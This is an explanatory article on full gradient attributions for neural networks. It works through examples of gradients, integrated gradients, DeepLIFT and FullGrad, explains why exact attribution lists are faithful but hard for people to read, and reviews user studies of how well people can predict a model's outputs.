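# Full gradient attributions: explanations that are faithful to a model but too long to read

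## What is a full gradient explanation, and why call it faithful but unreadable?

A full gradient explanation lists, for every feature of one particular input, how fast a machine-learning model's output would change if that feature changed slightly and all the others stayed the same. Researchers compute these lists for neural networks, the layered models behind most current image and language systems, because nobody can follow the arithmetic inside a network directly. The list is exact, and computing it takes about as much computation as running the model once. But it is as long as the input, which can mean thousands or millions of numbers for images, sound or text.

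### From four features to 150,528

A model here is a function f that takes d input features, x₁ to x_d, and returns one number, the score. The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the score changes as xᵢ changes and every other feature stays fixed. The gradient, ∇f(x), is the vector of all d partial derivatives, and it is "full" if none of them has been dropped or smoothed. An attribution is any list of numbers, one per feature, meant to measure how much each feature matters to one output, so the full gradient is one of many possible attributions.

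Take an invented lender that scores applicants with a linear model:

f(x) = 20 + 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 10x₄

Here x₁ is income in thousands, x₂ is debt in thousands, x₃ is years in the current job and x₄ is the number of missed payments. An applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 10, five years in the job and one missed payment scores 20 + 80 − 30 + 5 − 10 = 65. The gradient is (2, −3, 1, −10), so paying off 4 thousand of debt should raise the score by (−3) × (−4) = 12, and the model does return 77. Because the model is linear, the same four numbers hold for every applicant and for changes of any size, and together with the constant 20 they fully specify the model.

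A full gradient explanation meets a demanding standard of intelligibility. In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) propose that a model is intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how changing a feature will change the output. They prefer this standard to asking whether a person can reproduce the output itself, and linear models are their clearest example of intelligible models.

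An image classifier that takes pictures of 224 × 224 pixels in three colour channels has 150,528 input features. The gradient always has the same shape as the input, as Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) point out in *Right for the Right Reasons*, so it has 150,528 entries too. Reading them at one per second would take nearly 42 hours and cover only one image and one class. If the classifier chooses among 1,000 classes, each class has its own score and its own gradient, which comes to more than 150 million numbers per picture. A single entry might give the rate at which the "goldfinch" score responds to the green value of the pixel in row 117, column 62, which is accurate but useful to almost no one.

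In practice, people display the gradient as a saliency map, a picture in which larger magnitudes appear brighter. A viewer can take in the picture at a glance, but can't read the exact values from it or tell which are positive and which are negative. Ross and colleagues also reduced the number of entries they displayed, often keeping only those at least 0.67 times as large as the largest one, which tended to leave 2 to 5 percent of them. For the image classifier above, 2 to 5 percent would still be about 3,000 to 7,500 numbers.

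### Faithfulness, readability and two kinds of completeness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. The doctoral thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) separates it from correctness, which is whether the explanation gives a sound argument for the task. If the lender's model relied on an applicant's postcode, a faithful explanation would have to list the postcode, even if that is a poor reason for refusing a loan. One way to test faithfulness is by intervention, which means deliberately changing an input or a value inside the model and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. For a gradient, the predicted change in output is the sum of each entry times the change in its feature.

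An explanation is readable if a person can take it in and use it to predict or check the model in the time available. This depends on the reader as well as on the list. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a survey of mathematical definitions, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) define complexity by the mental effort an explanation demands, but they found that the formulas in use measure size in various ways. In their example, a loan applicant may have little time for a complex description, while a scientist studying protein interactions may happily spend much longer on a long one.

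"Completeness" is more troublesome, because the literature uses the word for two properties. One is coverage, the everyday sense, in which the explanation leaves nothing out. The other is what might be called the sum rule. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced a method, integrated gradients, which accumulates gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the input. A baseline is a reference input such as a black image. The attributions from this method satisfy an axiom that the paper calls completeness:

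a₁ + a₂ + … + a_d = f(x) − f(x′)

where aᵢ is the attribution to feature i, and x′ is the baseline. For a linear model, integrated gradients amount to multiplying each gradient entry by the distance between the feature and its baseline value. The table works this out for the loan applicant twice, once against a baseline of all zeros and once against a "typical" applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 12, two years in the job and no missed payments.

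| Feature | Applicant's value | Gradient entry | Attribution, zero baseline | Attribution, typical baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 2 | 80 | 20 |
| Debt | 10 | −3 | −30 | 6 |
| Years in job | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Sum | | −10 | 45 | 19 |

The sums of 45 and 19 satisfy the sum rule, because the zero baseline scores 20 and the typical applicant scores 46. Debt counts against the applicant when the baseline is zero and in their favour when it is the typical applicant, because the applicant's 10 thousand is more than zero but less than the typical 12 thousand. The gradient does not depend on a baseline. It covers every feature, but it breaks the sum rule because its entries add up to −10, which is neither the score nor a difference between scores.

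The opposite failure is just as easy to construct. An attribution that gives all 19 points to income and zero to everything else satisfies the sum rule but leaves out three features that matter. A milder version of the problem can occur even with a respectable method such as integrated gradients. For f(x) = x₁ × x₂, with the input (2, 3) and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients assign 3 to each feature. These attributions add up to the score of 6, but setting x₁ to zero lowers the score by 6, twice the attribution of x₁.

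Authors switch between the two senses of "completeness" with little warning. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) first states the sum rule as an equation, then concludes that the attributions "give a complete account of function change". That is fair if it means the sum leaves no remainder, but a newcomer could easily read it as a claim about coverage. Subhash and colleagues found the word also used for a measure that checks only whether an explanation has missed anything important. The sum rule also has several names: "efficiency" in *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024), "feature-additivity" in Camburu's thesis, and "summation-to-delta" elsewhere. The terminology has not settled since, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy with a reporting checklist, still lists completeness among the axioms for these methods.

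### Early statements of the conflict

Bonini's paradox, which comes from the study of simulation models, is that a model of a complex system becomes harder to understand as it becomes more complete. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) makes this point bluntly about neural networks. It judges an explanation by its interpretability and its completeness, meaning something close to coverage, and observes that one can always give a perfectly complete explanation of a network by revealing every mathematical operation and every parameter. For ResNet, a popular image classifier, that means about 50 million learned parameters and about 10 billion arithmetic operations for a single picture. Camburu uses the same extreme case. A network is a composition of functions, so one could explain any prediction by giving the full chain of functions applied to the input, but the explanation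 would be useless to a human.

Anyone with access to the network therefore already has a perfectly faithful explanation, and the difficulty is producing one that a person can also understand. The full gradient is already a drastic simplification. It has 150,528 entries, which makes it some 330 times shorter than ResNet's list of parameters, and it omits how the layers produced the score and concerns only one input at a time. Gilpin and colleagues count an explanation as more complete when it lets people anticipate the model's behaviour in more situations. By that measure, a gradient does well across the features of a single input but badly across different inputs.

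Weld and Bansal go further, writing that a full and accurate trace of a deep network's prediction would be far too complex to understand, and that any simplification of it sacrifices faithfulness. The claim about simplification seems too strong, at least for gradients. If the lender's model ignored years in the job, that derivative would be exactly zero for everyone, and listing the other three while noting that this one is zero would lose nothing. The claim holds when most derivatives are small but not zero, because every deletion then discards something true about the model. How much it discards depends on the model and on what the reader wants to know.

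Both papers propose ways to deal with the conflict. Weld and Bansal want interactive systems in which a user who doubts a short explanation can ask for a more detailed one. Gilpin and colleagues would grade a method along the whole curve from most interpretable to most complete, instead of at one point. They also consider it unethical to use a simplified description to win trust if users cannot understand its limitations.

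The earliest of these statements, by Ross and colleagues, applies most directly to gradients. They were mainly interested in penalising gradients during training, but in discussing limitations they call input gradients "necessarily faithful" to the model. They concede in the same passage that gradients may be difficult to interpret when individual features mean nothing to users, as with single pixels or the components of word2vec, a system that represents each word as a string of numbers. Gradients are necessarily faithful because they are computed from the model itself, not from a second model that might fit it badly. This faithfulness covers only what Ross and colleagues call a first-order description, a straight-line approximation of the model near one input.

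Ross and colleagues also had some evidence from a classifier they trained on a combined dataset of 30 tumour measurements and four flower measurements. Its average test accuracy fell from 92 to 81 percent when they removed the flower measurements from the test set, so it relied on them. The gradients showed this, but LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input, identified only one important feature, a tumour measurement. Ross and colleagues allow that this may be a pathological case for LIME. It is also an easy case for readability, because 34 named measurements fit on a page, and it tells us little about whether anyone could read the gradient of an image classifier.

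### Three obstacles to reading a gradient

A gradient can be unreadable because it has too many entries, because the entries have no individual meaning, or because the values hold only near one input. These problems can occur separately and call for different remedies, but people tend to group them together as "complexity".

Length alone is the mildest of these problems. Weld and Bansal describe a linear model that judges the sentiment of a text by adding up evidence from thousands of words. Nobody would read all its weights, but a person who wonders what would happen without the word "dreadful" can find the answer by looking up one weight. Length does prevent an overview. A reader who does not know which word to ask about may never find the weight that matters, and checking that the model has no objectionable behavior means going through all of them.

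Even a short list of gradients is useless if the reader doesn't know what its entries mean. Suppose a model takes a word vector with 50 components, and its gradient at component 17 is 0.8. A reader can get through all 50 numbers in a minute but will learn nothing from them, because nobody knows what component 17 stands for or what it would mean to increase it. Pixels have a milder form of this problem. Everyone knows what a pixel is, but Weld and Bansal say pixels are too low-level a representation to mean anything to users.

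The remaining obstacle is that a list for one input may not apply to another, even if it is short and plainly labelled. Suppose the lender's model replaced −10x₄ with −0.25x₁x₄, so that the penalty for a missed payment grew with income. The applicant above would still score 65, and the entry for missed payments would still be −10, but for someone with an income of 80 it would be −20. A reader who applied the first applicant's four-number list to the second would understate this entry by half. Subhash and colleagues warn that users often assume an explanation for one input applies to others that look similar. They also report that the raw gradients of real networks tend to be noisy, so the list can change a good deal between inputs that look alike.

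The image classifier has all three problems, and fixing some of them can leave the rest. LIME, for instance, can explain a picture using a few dozen regions instead of its pixels, which shortens the list and makes each entry something a person can point at. But the explanation still applies only to that picture and ones close to it. Weld and Bansal also note that an off-the-shelf program draws the regions, so their boundaries have nothing to do with how the classifier makes its decision. The explanation therefore loses some faithfulness too.

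## What does the full gradient get exactly right, and where does it stop?

For all but very small changes to the input, the full gradient is less reliable the more nonlinear the model is between the original input and the changed one.

### Predicting a change from the gradient

Let δ be a list of changes, one per feature, so that the changed input is x + δ. Imagine moving from x to x + δ in a straight line, with t running from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. At each point the score changes at the rate ∇f(x + tδ)·δ, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Adding up these rates along the line gives the exact change in the score:

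f(x + δ) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x + tδ)·δ dt

This formula needs the gradient at every point on the line, but the explanation supplies it only at the start. Using the starting gradient all the way along gives the first-order expansion:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ

The error comes from the gradient changing along the way. Suppose it changes by at most L per unit of distance, so that L is a bound on the model's curvature, and write ‖δ‖ for the length of δ. By point t the gradient has changed by at most L t‖δ‖, so the rate is wrong by at most L t‖δ‖². Adding this up from t = 0 to t = 1 gives

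|error| ≤ ½ L ‖δ‖²

A linear model has no curvature, so L is zero and the expansion is exact for changes of any size. For a curved model, making the change ten times smaller makes the bound a hundred times smaller.

The lender's model is curved in the variant where the penalty for a missed payment grows with income, f(x) = 20 + 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 0.25x₁x₄. For the applicant who scores 65, the gradient is (1.75, −3, 1, −10). If their income rises by 4 thousand and they miss one more payment, the gradient predicts a change of 1.75 × 4 − 10 = −3, but the score falls by 4, to 61. Here L is 0.25 and the squared length of δ is 4² + 1² = 17, so the bound on the error is 2.125. The actual error is 1.

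With images, the squared length of a change grows quickly. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Changing one value by 0.01 gives a squared length of 0.0001, but taking a patch of 50 × 50 pixels whose three channels are all 0.5 and setting it to 0 gives 7,500 × 0.25 = 1,875. The bound for the patch is almost 19 million times larger. The real error may be far smaller than the bound, but we cannot tell from the gradient alone.

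Many networks are built from ReLU, a function that returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that the space of inputs divides into regions and the network is a linear model inside each one. As Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) point out in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, the gradient is constant within a region, so the first-order expansion has no error there. The gradient can jump at the boundary between regions, where no finite L applies. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) give the example of a single unit, ReLU(x − 10), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. At x = 9.99 its gradient is 0, so the first-order expansion predicts that adding 5 to x will not change the output, but the output rises to 4.99.

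### Small edits and deletions

The gradient predicts the effect of small changes, such as slightly brightening a pixel or adding a little to an income. People usually ask about larger changes, such as deleting a word or blanking out part of a picture.

A common shortcut is to multiply each gradient entry by the feature's value. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this product as a first-order approximation of the change in output if the input is set to zero. The product actually approximates the fall in the score, so its sign is the opposite of the change's. This is the same first-order expansion with a large δ, so the error bound is loose.

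Words raise a further difficulty because they can't be changed by a small amount. Hechtlinger (2016), in *Interpretation of Prediction Models Using the Input Gradient*, trained a network to judge film reviews. The network first turns each word into 50 numbers, and Hechtlinger took the gradient with respect to those numbers. This gradient gives the effect of slightly changing the numbers for "dreadful", but the changed numbers probably don't correspond to any word. Deleting "dreadful" is a much bigger change, and it also moves every later word to a new position.

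The gradient can sometimes predict the effect of large changes. In a second experiment, Hechtlinger represented each review as a list of ones and zeros marking which words it contained, and trained a network with two hidden layers. He computed gradients as if the ones and zeros could vary continuously, averaged them over the test reviews, and used the average as a linear classifier. It agreed with the network on 24,907 of 25,000 reviews. Hechtlinger concluded that the network had learned an almost linear rule, which would explain why local slopes worked so well for adding or removing whole words. But showing this required comparing thousands of predictions, and the gradient for a single review could not have shown it.

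Groups of features are even harder to handle. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of a bicycle in a photograph, which is still recognisable if any one pixel is missing but may not be if all the pixels of a wheel are. If every pixel in the wheel has a gradient entry near zero, the expansion predicts almost no effect from removing them together, because it only adds up their individual effects.

### When the output stops responding

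The same problem can arise with only two features. Shrikumar and colleagues use a small network that computes

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

The output rises with x₁ + x₂ until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1, so either input alone can raise it from 0 to 1. The gradient at the input (1, 1) is (0, 0), even though the two inputs together raised the output from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1, an effect researchers call saturation.

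The gradient is accurate here, and not only for tiny changes. Setting either x₁ or x₂ alone to zero leaves the output at 1, as the gradient predicts. The prediction is wrong only if the sum falls below 1, as it does when both inputs are set to zero. Shrikumar and colleagues stress that methods that remove one feature at a time fail in the same way.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* treats the zeros as a defect. Its sensitivity axiom requires a feature to receive a nonzero attribution if the input and baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. Gradients violate this axiom. For example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, but its gradient at 2 is zero. The axiom does not strictly cover the example with two inputs, since both differ from the baseline, but the zeros there still violate the sum rule because they do not add up to 1.

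Zero correctly describes what a small change would do now, but it is the wrong answer for someone who wants to know why the output is 1 instead of 0.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients answer the second question. For each feature, the method averages the partial derivative along the line from the baseline x′ to the input x, then multiplies the average by the distance that the feature has travelled:

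IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example both inputs equal α at every point on the line. The derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 until α reaches ½, where x₁ + x₂ = 1, and 0 after that. So

IG₁ = (1 − 0) × (∫₀^½ 1 dα + ∫_½^1 0 dα) = ½

By symmetry x₂ also receives ½, and the two attributions add up to the full rise of 1. The sum rule holds for any continuous network that is differentiable almost everywhere, for the same reason that the integral at the start of this section is exact. When the line runs from the baseline x′ to the input x, so that δ = x − x′, splitting that integral into one part per feature gives the integrated gradients. In practice a computer approximates the integral with a sum. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5 percent of the exact change in output, although a translation network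 needed 100 to 1,000.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) interprets each attribution, such as the ½ here, as a contribution to part of the change in output. That is a reasonable way to account for the change, but, as with the product x₁ × x₂ earlier, the attribution doesn't predict the effect of removing one feature. In this case, removing one feature doesn't change the output.

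The split also depends on choices that the model does not determine. Both attributions are zero if the baseline is (1, 0), because the output is already 1 there. x₁ gets all the credit if the baseline is (0, 0) and the path raises x₁ to 1 before changing x₂. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* defends the straight-line path partly because it treats features with interchangeable roles equally. The paper compares integrated gradients with the Shapley–Shubik method, which averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could switch from baseline to input values. For min(x₁, x₂), moving from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, while Shapley–Shubik gives half to each feature. The paper says that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

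Shrikumar and colleagues have a cheaper alternative called DeepLIFT, which also gives ½ to each input in the saturated example. It replaces the slope inside each unit with a ratio of changes between the baseline and the input. The ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is ½ where the slope at (1, 1) is zero. This takes a single backward pass through the network, but it gives up something that the gradient gets right. A gradient depends only on the function that the network computes and not on how the network is wired, a property called implementation invariance. Take these two networks:

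- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks give the same output for every input, and at (3, 1) both have the gradient (1, −1). With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients are (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT's basic rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for one network and (2, −1) for the other. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* explains that attributions which differ between such networks may carry information about the architecture as well as the function. Information about the architecture doesn't help a reader who wants to know how the output depends on the inputs.

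### Full-gradients and the missing constant

Srinivas and Fleuret handle saturation without a baseline. Their method, full-gradients, keeps the input gradient and adds one term for each bias. A bias is a constant that the network learns in training and adds during its calculation, like the 20 in the lender's original score. The input gradient doesn't directly measure these constants. If the lender replaced the 20 with 50, every applicant would get 30 more points, but every gradient would stay the same.

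In a ReLU network with no biases, doubling the input doubles the output, and the same holds for any positive multiple. It follows that the output equals ∇f(x)·x. With biases this fails, but one can restore it by treating each bias as an extra input, so that doubling the inputs and the biases together doubles the output. This gives

f(x; b) = ∇ₓf(x; b)·x + ∇_b f(x; b)·b

where b is the list of biases. The first part is the input-gradient term, and the second contains one term per bias, each equal to the bias multiplied by the output's derivative with respect to it.

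The saturated network has two biases, both equal to 1, one outside the ReLU and one inside it. The table gives every term at three inputs.

| Input | x₁ term | x₂ term | Inner bias | Outer bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.3) | 0.2 | 0.3 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At (1, 1) the full gradient gives all the credit to the outer bias, which is a constant. The contributions add up to the correct output, but no input gets any credit, so the explanation doesn't show which detector rang the bell. The outer bias contributes the same amount at (0, 0), where the output is 0. The difference between the two cases is in the inner bias, which contributes −1 at (0, 0) and nothing at (1, 1), where the ReLU is off.

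Shrikumar and colleagues object to crediting biases. In their example of ReLU(x − 10), multiplying the gradient by the input assigns just over 10 to x and −10 to the bias as soon as x passes 10, although the output is still close to zero. DeepLIFT never assigns credit to a bias. Srinivas and Fleuret reply that methods that avoid this by using a baseline make the attribution depend on the user's choice of baseline, so it is better to credit some of the model's parameters as well as its inputs.

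Biases can matter to a network's output. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, report an experiment in which a network's bias part alone correctly classified more than 30 percent of test images in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. This is possible because the input determines which ReLUs are active, and therefore which biases reach the output.

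### Why no saliency map has both properties

Srinivas and Fleuret designed full-gradients to satisfy two properties. Weak dependence means that the explanation depends only on the weights and bias of the linear model in the input's region, so it stays the same as long as the input remains in that region. Completeness, as they define it, means that a fixed rule can recover the output from the explanation and the input. This is looser than the sum rule, since the rule need not be addition. They also allow a version with a baseline, in which the rule recovers the difference between two outputs from the explanations for both inputs.

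They argue that no saliency map with exactly one number per feature can satisfy both properties in general. Inside one region, a model with D features has the form w·x + b, which takes D weights and one constant to specify. Under weak dependence, the map can depend only on those D + 1 numbers. Since the map contains only D numbers, two different linear models must share the same map. Their outputs differ somewhere in the region, so no fixed rule can compute both outputs from the same map and input. For example, the two lenders with constants of 20 and 50 have the same gradient map for the applicant, (2, −3, 1, −10), but one gives a score of 65 and the other 95.

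The counting step assumes that the map varies continuously with the weights and bias, though Srinivas and Fleuret don't state this. Without continuity, one could pack D + 1 numbers into D by interleaving their digits, but nobody would want to read such a map, so this exception matters little in practice. A baseline helps more, but only when it lies in the same region as the input. The constant then cancels, and the gradient alone recovers the difference in output. The impossibility result applies again when the two lie in different regions, as (0, 0) and (1, 1) do in the saturated network.

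Integrated gradients satisfy the sum rule, so they cannot satisfy weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a function equal to x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients are (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5), (4, 4) at (2, 2) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). The more important feature appears to change from x₂ to x₁, although the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂ at all three inputs. Their function is zero everywhere else, so it has jumps, which a ReLU network cannot have. But the objection doesn't depend on the jumps, because the continuous function x₁ + 3x₂ + 2ReLU(x₁ − 1) − 2ReLU(x₂ − 1) gives the same attributions.

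This behaviour is less clearly a fault. Integrated gradients depend on the whole path from the baseline to the input, and when the path is longer, more of its length lies in the region where x₁ dominates. Someone who wants the sensitivities at the input itself can use the gradient.

Full-gradients escape the impossibility result by having more entries than a saliency map, D + F for a model with D inputs and F biases. The extra entries correct the sum, but they make an already unreadable list much longer. In an image network, the same bias acts at many positions, and one can keep a separate term for each. A layer with 64 filters applied at 224 × 224 positions would then add about 3.2 million terms to the 150,528 entries of the input gradient.

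Srinivas and Fleuret also combine the terms into one saliency map, called FullGrad. In their experiments, they took absolute values, rescaled them, and enlarged the smaller maps to match the image. In one test they blacked out the pixels that each method ranked as least important, and FullGrad's choices changed the classifier's output least. This is evidence that FullGrad can find unimportant pixels, but it is still a saliency map, and Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that it cannot have both properties. Wang and colleagues add that the implementation leaves out biases in the network's fully connected layers.

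Another weakness is that the division of credit among biases depends on how the network is wired. The function x₁ + x₂ − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is identical to the saturated example, but it has no outer bias, so at (1, 1) all the credit goes to the bias inside the ReLU. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists FullGrad as implementation invariant without qualification. This holds for the total credit given to biases, which always equals f(x) − ∇f(x)·x, but not for how the method divides it.

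### Is a gradient causal?

A gradient describes the effect of intervening on a model's inputs, so an input is a cause in this sense if changing it changes the output. Integrated gradients rest on a related idea. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* justifies the baseline on the grounds that people blame a cause by imagining its absence.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* uses a stricter meaning of "causal", taken from Judea Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for working out what happens when someone sets a variable instead of observing it. On this view, a cause is something in the world, and changing it may change other features too. The paper classes all gradient-based methods as associational. It says they become causal only under assumptions about the process that generated the data, which researchers rarely state and which are true even less often.

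Returning to the lender's original linear model, suppose the applicant's income goes up by 4 thousand. There are at least three ways to understand the question of what happens to the score:

- **Editing the form.** Only the income entry changes, and the score rises by 2 × 4 = 8, as the gradient predicts.
- **Getting a raise.** The applicant uses some of the money to pay off 2 thousand of debt, which adds another 6 points, so the score rises by 14.
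- **Comparing applicants.** People who earn 4 thousand more might also carry 5 thousand more debt, perhaps because they have larger mortgages. If they are otherwise alike, their scores would be 8 − 15 = −7 points different on average.

The gradient is an exact answer to the question about the form. Answering the question about the raise also requires knowing how income affects debt, and the taxonomy is right to warn against confusing the two. But "associational" seems the wrong word for a plain gradient. An association is a pattern in data, like the comparison between applicants, and computing a gradient requires no data beyond a single input. The taxonomy says these methods work relative to a chosen reference distribution, which is true of methods that average over many baselines but not of the gradient.

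Researchers have a similar disagreement about Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over different combinations of other features. According to the taxonomy, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favour setting absent features to reference values by intervention, because conditioning on the observed features confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland argue for conditioning in risk management, because interventions can test the model on combinations of features that never occur in the data.

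That objection also bears on gradients. Suppose two sensors always report the same temperature, so that x₁ = x₂ in every record. The models 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ then make identical predictions on the data, but their gradients are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). The gradient correctly shows which sensors each model uses, so an engineer can tell which models would fail if the first sensor broke, but it doesn't show what makes the temperature rise.

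## Why can people not read a long list of exact attributions?

An exact gradient is useful only to people who can work something out from it, such as what the model will output or when it will go wrong. Researchers test this by showing people a model's weights, or maps of what it responds to, and asking them to predict its outputs. Many participants struggle, even though what they are shown is usually much simpler than the full gradient of an image classifier.

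### Working through a model by hand

These tests build on the idea of simulatability. Lipton (2016) suggests in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people fully understand a model if they can use its inputs and parameters to work through every calculation in a reasonable time. He admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human cognition is so limited that the ambiguity covers only several orders of magnitude.

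On this view, no type of model is readable in itself. The lender's model takes four multiplications and four additions, which anyone can do on paper. A linear model of a 224 × 224 colour picture takes the same kind of arithmetic, but almost 38,000 times as much. Lipton concludes that a linear model with enough features may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about rules, since nobody can work out a decision in their head from a very large number of them, even if each one is simple.

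Researchers largely disagree on where the limit lies. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) puts it at a linear regression with two variables or a decision tree two levels deep, which seems too strict if the reader can work on paper. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that there is no standard way to measure simulatability, and uses multiple-choice questions about a formula's output instead.

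Lipton also distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed for one prediction. A decision tree with 1,024 leaves may need only ten yes-or-no questions for any one input. Similarly, a reader needs only one or two entries of a gradient when one or two features change, but needs all of them when the whole picture changes.

Working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they use it, limits mental arithmetic, but it doesn't set a maximum length for a printed list, because the numbers are on the page. Someone adding up contributions on paper has to remember only the running total and the current entry. Memory matters more when a reader has to compare many entries or spot a pattern spread across them. There is some evidence that grouping matters as well as length. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018)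 describes a 2019 study by Lage and colleagues on models made of if-then rules, in which both the size of the model and the number of "cognitive chunks" in it affected how well laypeople could simulate it.

### Two weights or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. In the first three experiments, the model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and the researchers either showed its weights or hid them. The two-feature and eight-feature versions predicted the same price for every apartment but one, so the groups differed almost only in how the model looked.

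The weights of a linear model are its full gradient, so participants who saw the weights had an exact explanation with only two or eight named entries.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, most of whom had to guess each of the model's predictions before seeing it. People who saw two weights guessed most accurately. People who saw eight did worse than the other three groups that had a model, taken together, even though they had the most information. Because those three groups include the two-weight group, this comparison doesn't prove that seeing eight weights is worse than seeing none. The largest gap in average error between any two groups was $129,000, for apartments that sold for $1.2 million on average. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, showed the same pattern.

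The researchers also tested whether visible weights helped people catch the model's mistakes. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 per bathroom and valued the apartment at $1.5 million, which the researchers were confident was too high. People who could see the weight on bathrooms had enough information to spot the problem. But in both experiments, they stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who could not see the weights.

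In the third experiment, 1,000 participants gave their own estimates for every apartment before they saw the model, and this difference disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two causes of the earlier difference. The weights might have distracted people from the odd layout, and people who could simulate the model well might have anchored on its inflated price. In the fourth experiment, the 800 participants therefore didn't make their own estimates first, and half of them got a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the model when they got no warning, but made no significant difference when they did.

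This fits the explanation that the display contained too much for people to notice what mattered. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues distinguish this visual overload from overloaded working memory, though they did not measure attention directly. The fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, so even a short list of exact weights can hinder people.

The participants were laypeople, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists over-trusted and misused two interpretability tools. One was the InterpretML version of generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature, and the other was SHAP, a package for computing attributions based on Shapley values. Neither tool displays a full gradient, but the finding suggests that technical training doesn't guarantee that people will read attributions correctly.

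### Do more faithful maps help more?

With an image classifier, people look at a map instead of a list of weights. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) tested six kinds of map in experiments with 1,150 online participants. Participants studied five images along with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, a map for each image. They then predicted the classifier's output for seven new images without maps, and went through this cycle three times. Because the new images had no maps, participants had to use what they had learned about the classifier and could not read the answer off a map.

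In the first of three tasks, a classifier used the background to tell huskies from wolves. The second task involved two families of leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart, and the third used kit foxes and red foxes, which the classifier often confused. The table scores each method's usefulness by comparing participants' accuracy with that of people who trained without maps. A score of 1 means no benefit, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

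| Map shown in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad (averaged gradients) | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM (a coarse map of regions) | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (covers parts of the image) | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Control map that ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

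The plain gradient tied for the best score on leaves. After one round, people who had trained with it predicted 83.2 percent of the classifier's outputs correctly, compared with 70.1 percent for people who had trained without maps. So people can learn something from the gradient when it is shown as a picture. But it gave no significant benefit on the other two tasks, and no method helped with the foxes.

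The table is also a rough check on whether people find it easier to think about removing features than about changing them slightly. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) connects removal-based methods such as Occlusion with "subtractive counterfactual reasoning", in which people judge what something contributed by imagining it gone. If such reasoning made a map easier to use, Occlusion should have beaten the plain gradient on all three tasks, but it did so only for huskies and wolves.

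Colin and colleagues first tested whether maps sometimes fail to help people because they are unfaithful to the classifier. They measured faithfulness with a common test called deletion, which removes the pixels a method ranks highest and records how far the classifier's score falls. The results did not predict which maps would help people. If anything, the relationship was slightly negative, and some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful by this test.

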